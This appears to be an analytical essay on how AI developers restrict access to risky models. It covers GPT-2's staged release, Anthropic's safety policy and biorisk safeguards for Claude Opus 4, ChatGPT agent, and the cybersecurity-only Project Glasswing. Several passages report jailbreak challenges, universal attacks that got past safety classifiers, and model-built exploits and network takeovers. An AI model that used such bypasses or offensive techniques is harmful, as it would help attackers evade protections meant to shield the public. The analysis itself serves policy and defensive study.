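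EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure, because no patch could protect society against fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Staged release later added dates, but with no patch to wait for, the delay only gave people time to become more sceptical and developers time to improve detectors.

Zhang thought the danger was exaggerated. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He believed people could protect themselves from deception if they knew it could happen, so he wanted GPT-2's abilities to be as widely known as possible. Photoshop had not destroyed public trust, he argued, because everyone knew about it. But general suspicion doesn't help a reader identify which article is fake, and the readers Kreps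 and McCain studied excused even obvious errors.

Zhang also found GPT-2's writing incoherent. In OpenAI's best-known sample, the model described unicorns as having one horn and then four. Zhang softened this criticism after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong set of samples and that typical ones were much closer to the ones OpenAI had showcased. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, pointed to a test in which a model must predict a word from a long passage. The score, called perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best model and 1 to 2 for people.

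The harm to research was easier to see. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious users from copying it. Howard similarly argued that a government could easily spend $100,000 on spreading lies during an election, while the people trying to detect them might not have the money to build the same tool. He still saw value in a few months' warning, and said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

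OpenAI mainly answered that it was testing a norm for later, more capable systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that anyone building artificial general intelligence would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI would have to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good in this case because copying was so easy, but agreed that it might set a useful precedent.

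Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers held back their largest versions at first, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models. The experiment succeeded in starting a discussion and rehearsing a procedure. Whether it prevented harm is almost impossible to assess, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The delay may explain the lack of visible misuse, but it is also possible that the model was never very dangerous.

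### From GPT-3 to closed papers

OpenAI didn't repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It published a detailed paper in May 2020 and opened an interface to selected customers in June, but it never released the weights. OpenAI explained that selling access would pay for its research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control. Withholding the weights served both safety and business, because controlling access let OpenAI cut off abusive users and charge customers. Comparable models with public weights took more than two years to appear.

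Researchers who used the interface depended on OpenAI to keep its models available. In early 2023 the company gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model, and so made at least 100 published papers harder to reproduce.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped explaining how it had built the model. In its 98-page technical report, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for giving no details of the architecture, including the model's size, or of the hardware, computing power, data and training method (Schmidt, *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, 2023). It did publish safety tests and commit to independent auditing.

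The two reasons, competition and safety, apply to different people. Knowing how many processors OpenAI used would help a company training a rival model, but not someone who wants GPT-4 to write a phishing message. Secrecy towards rivals can also be defended on safety grounds because, as Bostrom argued, a developer with a longer lead can spend more of it on precautions. But that argument works only if the developer uses the lead that way, and OpenAI made no such promise in the passage. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected it to become more important. OpenAI was publishing less, as it had forecast in its Charter, but largely because of competition, a reason the Charter hadn't mentioned.

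Google DeepMind, whose researchers had continued to publish heavily, became more selective as well. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the company had introduced tougher vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The staff mainly described an effort to keep Google's competitive edge. Such an embargo restricts different work than one based on expected harm would. It can delay a harmless way of making models cheaper to run while allowing publication of a dangerous result that no competitor could sell.

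## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025: biological risk that could not be ruled out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the general public, with new safeguards to stop people using it to make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could help anyone make one, but under its own rules, being unable to rule this out was reason enough to add the safeguards. Two months later OpenAI made much the same decision about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model, but both companies combined general release of these newer models with trusted access, which OpenAI was still setting up.

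### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Other leading developers followed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from around the time of Opus 4's release, notes that these plans were voluntary because the United States had no binding rules for frontier models.

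The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied to Opus 4 took effect eight days before the model's release. It links capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as the number rises. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Until Opus 4, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2.

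A model requires ASL-3 once it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. It reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. This raises N but not S in the earlier expression for expected harm. The next threshold is substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. It set no threshold for hacking, partly because defenders might use the same abilities, and promised only to keep assessing the risk and to consider tiered access.

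Anthropic had to test a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The tests had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic promised that if it couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It could then release the model only with ASL-3 safeguards and after confirming that ASL-4 wasn't needed.

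At Anthropic, one team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The company consulted outside experts, but none of them could block the release.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is below the threshold, but a good result leaves the question open. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually require trials with people, and Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests.

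Anthropic ran one controlled trial of uplift. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps. The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (about 1.7 times the control score) and 63% for people using Opus 4 (about 2.5 times). Every plan still contained at least one critical failure.

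| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, like the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
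| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Designing viral DNA that also evades screening by DNA suppliers | Success at both, for at least one pathogen | Never both |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These results were mixed. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the questions about biological weapons, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. It passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task but not the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

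The uplift trial was too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below Anthropic's limits. Anthropic gives both averages a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both limits. The measured ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The upper limit could not be reached from the measured baseline, since five times 25% is 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* records a reply in which Anthropic acknowledged that the measure was "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said it was one of several.

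The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to protect its next top model more strongly, whether or not tests showed the need. It wanted practice with the safeguards before they became essential. Opus 4's results then made ASL-3 an obligation under the policy. Anthropic called the step provisional and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

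### What ASL-3 added

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and replies in real time and block the dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, and generated artificial examples of each. Slower programs searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 to outsiders who reported a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, a form of trusted access.

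Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tested these measures. In a public challenge, people tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 test prompts, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

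Both results may overstate how well the deployed system resists jailbreaks. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than those in the public challenge and had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. The automated test covered only known jailbreaks. Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to exist on at most 10 to 20% of days, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. It accepted this because it thought a would-be attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It was less sure of its protection against someone who gets a good plan quickly and carries it out without further help. Yet its uplift trial resembled this second case, because participants wrote a complete plan in at most two days.

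The threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed posed most of the risk. Outside testers got around Opus 4's defences on chemical weapons, and *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* includes Anthropic's reply that these attacks were outside the scope of its strongest protections.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. A second person had to approve any employee's access to them, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. The standard did not cover state hackers who specifically targeted the company, or "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days before it first had to meet the standard, Anthropic broadened the insider exclusion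 to include the employees best placed to steal the weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could search the web, run code and carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level in its Preparedness Framework for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) still thought that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

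OpenAI's previous models had already come close to the High level, and the company reasoned that several recent improvements, each minor alone, could together bring a model to that level. With GPT-2, it had treated a small gap between models as a reason to release. Treating a series of small gaps as a reason for caution makes more sense, because the risk depends on what a model can do, not on how much it improves on the last one.

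Seven biosecurity experts each tried a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards for three to five hours. They thought it would mostly help people with some laboratory experience, such as graduate students. It also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI gave a pre-release version of the product to people with scientific backgrounds outside biology, who took hour-long written quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. With ordinary web search, they averaged 37.8% on anthrax and 44.7% on abrin. With ChatGPT agent, they averaged 36.9% and 50.5%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only large effects and found none. Because these people used the product and not the version without safeguards, their scores are better evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it than of the model's underlying knowledge.

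OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model classified replies as dangerous or safe. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all before release. OpenAI was also building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers that other users couldn't get.

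*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical reading of the system card, objected that OpenAI hadn't stated whether it met its own security standard for a High model, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly check it. OpenAI took the same precaution with its next main model, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

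### The burden of proof and the cost of error

Under a simple threshold, a developer doesn't have to act until someone shows that a model is dangerous. The "cannot rule out" rule requires the developer to add safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe enough. However, the developer also chooses the tests, sets the limits and judges the results. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could decide that a result of 2.53 was comfortably below a limit of 2.8.

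The case for the rule depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let q be the chance that the model is over the threshold, L the expected yearly loss if it is over and has no extra safeguards, r the share of that loss the safeguards prevent, and C their yearly cost. The safeguards are worth having if

q × r × L > C

Suppose that a model over the threshold creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, so L is $1 billion. If the safeguards prevent half of this loss and cost $25 million, they are worth having whenever q is above 5%, so a developer that waits until it is 90% sure the model is over the threshold will wait far too long. If the safeguards are so easy to jailbreak that they prevent only a twentieth of the loss, q has to exceed 50%, so testing the classifiers matters as much as testing the model.

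The same calculation shows why a developer might add safeguards but still release the model. Suppose that withholding it would deprive users of $2 billion of benefits. Safeguards would already prevent half of the loss, so withholding the model would prevent at most another $500 million, even if it were certainly over the threshold. These figures are invented, and Anthropic did no such calculation. It wrote that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, and it settled for putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm.

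False alarms do harm, though the harm is easier to reverse than an epidemic. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. When Anthropic retrained a classifier against new jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.5%, but the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions in an advanced biology set, up from 17.9%. Exemptions help organisations that already have a relationship with Anthropic. An independent biologist or a small laboratory abroad is more likely to put up with the blocking or use another model.

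Developers come to depend on the rule as models master the written tests, because it at least gives a definite answer when better evidence is lacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on the virology questions, yet Anthropic had judged it to be well below the threshold. By the time of Opus 4 the test was saturated, meaning scores were too high to be informative. Anthropic could write harder questions, which the next model might also answer, or run trials with people, which take longer and cost more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 survey of seven leading developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

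But it doesn't show how dangerous a model is, and once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out. For the updated Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* prioritizes tests for ruling out ASL-4 and lists only some additional automated tests for ASL-3. Written tests have the same problem at ASL-4. One set of questions on creative biology had no agreed pass mark, and its designers expected human experts to score about 10%. Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, and Opus 4 scored 45%.

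### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Growing a virus takes manual skill that planning a weapon on paper does not, and people usually learn that skill from a teacher. Soon after the release of Opus 4, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned whether developers' tests measured an amateur's chance of developing a weapon. The best evidence so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

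The participants were 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

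Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. This difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of people with it succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and people with AI finished about six days sooner. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

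With so few successes, comparing completion rates could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Even when they didn't finish, people with AI got further on average, and the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

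The study suggests that Opus 4 and its rivals would not have made many beginners competent at virology in a summer. That makes it more likely, but not certain, that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The participants already had a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the steps as separate tasks. But they could use AI only during sessions, after four hours of training, and a determined person might learn to use it better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Their result also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.53, because they counted successful laboratory work and Anthropic graded written plans.

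The trial began a month after Anthropic released Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nine months after the release. A developer that waited for such evidence would either hold each model back for most of a year or release it unprotected and find out later whether it was dangerous. This delay is a good argument for the "cannot rule out" rule, even if the rule turns out to have been overcautious about Opus 4. The delay also limits what the trial can show about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those tested.

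### The policy's 2026 versions

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced the third version of its policy, which it revised four more times by July. The 2025 policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this commitment and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Bostrom described the same race between developers, which Anthropic uses here as a reason to loosen its commitment.

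Under the old policy, Anthropic could release a model if it showed that the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which must explain whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The recommendations still place the burden of proof on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the lower biological threshold but doesn't guarantee that it will.

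Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A company that can't release its next model until the safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them, and the work on ASL-3 before Opus 4 suggests that this worked at least once. A public goal puts less pressure on a company than a condition for release. GovAI nevertheless preferred honesty about the policy's limits to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

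Anthropic also rewrote the thresholds, which no longer mention radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower threshold still concerns people with basic technical training, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold no longer refers to states. A model reaches it if a well-funded team developing a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

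Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because written tests had stopped being informative about novices by the time of Opus 4, and nobody can ethically run a trial in which a team develops a new pathogen as deadly as the threshold describes. Even a timely warning would now change less than it would have in 2025, when Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. The 2026 policy instead commits the company to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and to advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to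 the threat.

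## Claude Mythos Preview and access for defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. About 50 organisations got access, only for cybersecurity. A year earlier, Anthropic had been able to sell Claude Opus 4 to everyone while blocking one narrow subject, biological weapons. Hacking is harder to block, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the sender wants to repair the program or attack it.

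### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company reached its decision. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February, the day Anthropic announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In testing, the model was able, without human help, to find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic then decided to give it to a few partners for defensive use.

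In a footnote, Anthropic states that the decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The system card assesses four risks under the policy: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, models that act against their developer's wishes, and AI that speeds up AI research. It does not assess hacking under the policy. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

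Anthropic therefore restricted the model because of a danger for which its policy set no threshold. Its willingness to act on what it found is commendable, but outsiders had no written standard for judging whether the restriction was justified or when it should end. Anthropic's one stated condition for releasing models of this class was better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it didn't say how reliable those safeguards had to be.

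### Evidence from benchmarks and real software

By April 2026 the usual tests of hacking ability had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking-competition puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. A model can also do well on known flaws by remembering them from its training data, so Anthropic's researchers turned to zero-days, which nobody has reported and a model therefore can't have memorised.

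*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws the model found in widely used software. The oldest it mentions had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The FFmpeg flaw was not especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers have fixed all of these flaws.

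A thousand search runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Users also needed little expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a remote machine and had a working attack by morning. This raises both N, the number of people able to act, and p, their chance of success, in the earlier expression for expected harm.

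The biggest improvement was in building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build exploits from the underlying flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack, and almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since patched. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for avoiding a general release. Anthropic's researchers were most worried that the model could combine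 several steps into a complete attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment.

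No defenders were active on these networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The institute expected better results with more computing power. By late May the model had completed both networks.

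### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own programs and open-source ones, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses.

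Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After those ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised a public report within 90 days.

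Partners got a model with fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer would. Anthropic's classifiers sorted requests into three groups: uses that are almost never harmless, such as writing computer worms; uses that are sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as building exploits; and common uses that carry some risk, such as looking for flaws. For partners, the classifiers monitored these requests without blocking them, because a defender may need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Protection therefore depended mainly on which partners Anthropic chose and whether it noticed misuse afterwards.

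Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and companies and non-profits whose software many others use. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

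The theory behind the programme is that defenders gain if they fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Suppose a model can find V serious flaws, defenders fix k of them a month, and their head start lasts h months. When attackers get an equally capable model, V − kh of those flaws remain. Restricting access can increase h but does not increase k, which depends on how quickly people can check reports, write patches and test them.

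In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Counting from April, that gave defenders 8 to 14 months, which is a rough estimate of h.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Organisations that repaired their own software did well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, gives this figure and says that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic gave no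 total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

Better figures exist for open-source software, where Anthropic scanned the code and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the first counts from a page that Anthropic set up to track its reports. Anthropic (2026) gives the later counts, which include flaws found by its other models.

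| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers patched just under 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 they knew about but had not patched, even if Anthropic reported no more. In May, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws it had already found to prove serious. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers could fix 800 to 1,400 flaws during a head start of 8 to 14 months. Even if they fixed only serious flaws, that would be between a fifth and just over a third of the serious flaws Anthropic expected.

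This calculation is rough. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches, and some of the unpatched reports are wrong or too recent for anyone to have acted on. But a patch protects only people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks, so a capable model shortens the time users have to update.

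Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be verified, reported and patched, rather than how fast they could be found. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Patching a serious flaw takes only about two weeks on average, but someone first has to reproduce it, judge how bad it is and write a report. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

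Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to participating maintainers before a person has checked them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 reports covered by his published results, 19 weren't security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision. Stenberg had to read all 19 mistaken reports to find out that they were wrong, although curl is only one carefully examined program and may not be typical.

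Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, a much better result than curl's, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A maintainer gains nothing from a correct report of a flaw that someone else has already reported.

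The model's severity ratings were also less reliable than they first appeared. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical, and they confirmed only 62% as both real and that serious. The samples may have differed, but the larger one is the better guide to how much urgent work there was.

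### VulnCheck's case against Glasswing

The harshest criticism came from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this a "staggering failure". The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, but Anthropic's own total on the same date was 629. Even 629 fixes would be under 2% of all findings, so the criticism still holds, though most of the other findings were candidates that nobody had checked.

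VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers should rarely get to use a flaw that defenders find first and fix before publishing the details. A comparison with how often attackers exploited similar flaws that Anthropic hadn't found would be more informative.

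His point about duplicates is stronger. Between September and November, the ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings are the same flaw, so most of this increase is weak evidence of what others can find. However, VulnCheck had earlier described an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Where others can already find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protects less, and a report that waits months for review may be useless by the time it arrives.

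A long wait for a patch also gives word of the flaw more time to leak. A rumour that a flaw existed was of limited use to an attacker when finding it took a skilled person weeks. But an attacker with a capable model could start searching the program named in the rumour that same day. Restricting Mythos Preview wouldn't stop an attacker who had another model good enough for the search.

### Marketing, and claims outsiders couldn't check

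On the Core Memory podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Anthropic did benefit from the attention. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities to future customers, and critics had made the same complaint about OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019. But OpenAI soon restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users, which suggests that it also saw a reason beyond publicity to keep such a model from the general public, though Anthropic may still have exaggerated.

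In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that he couldn't know this without the details Anthropic had withheld.

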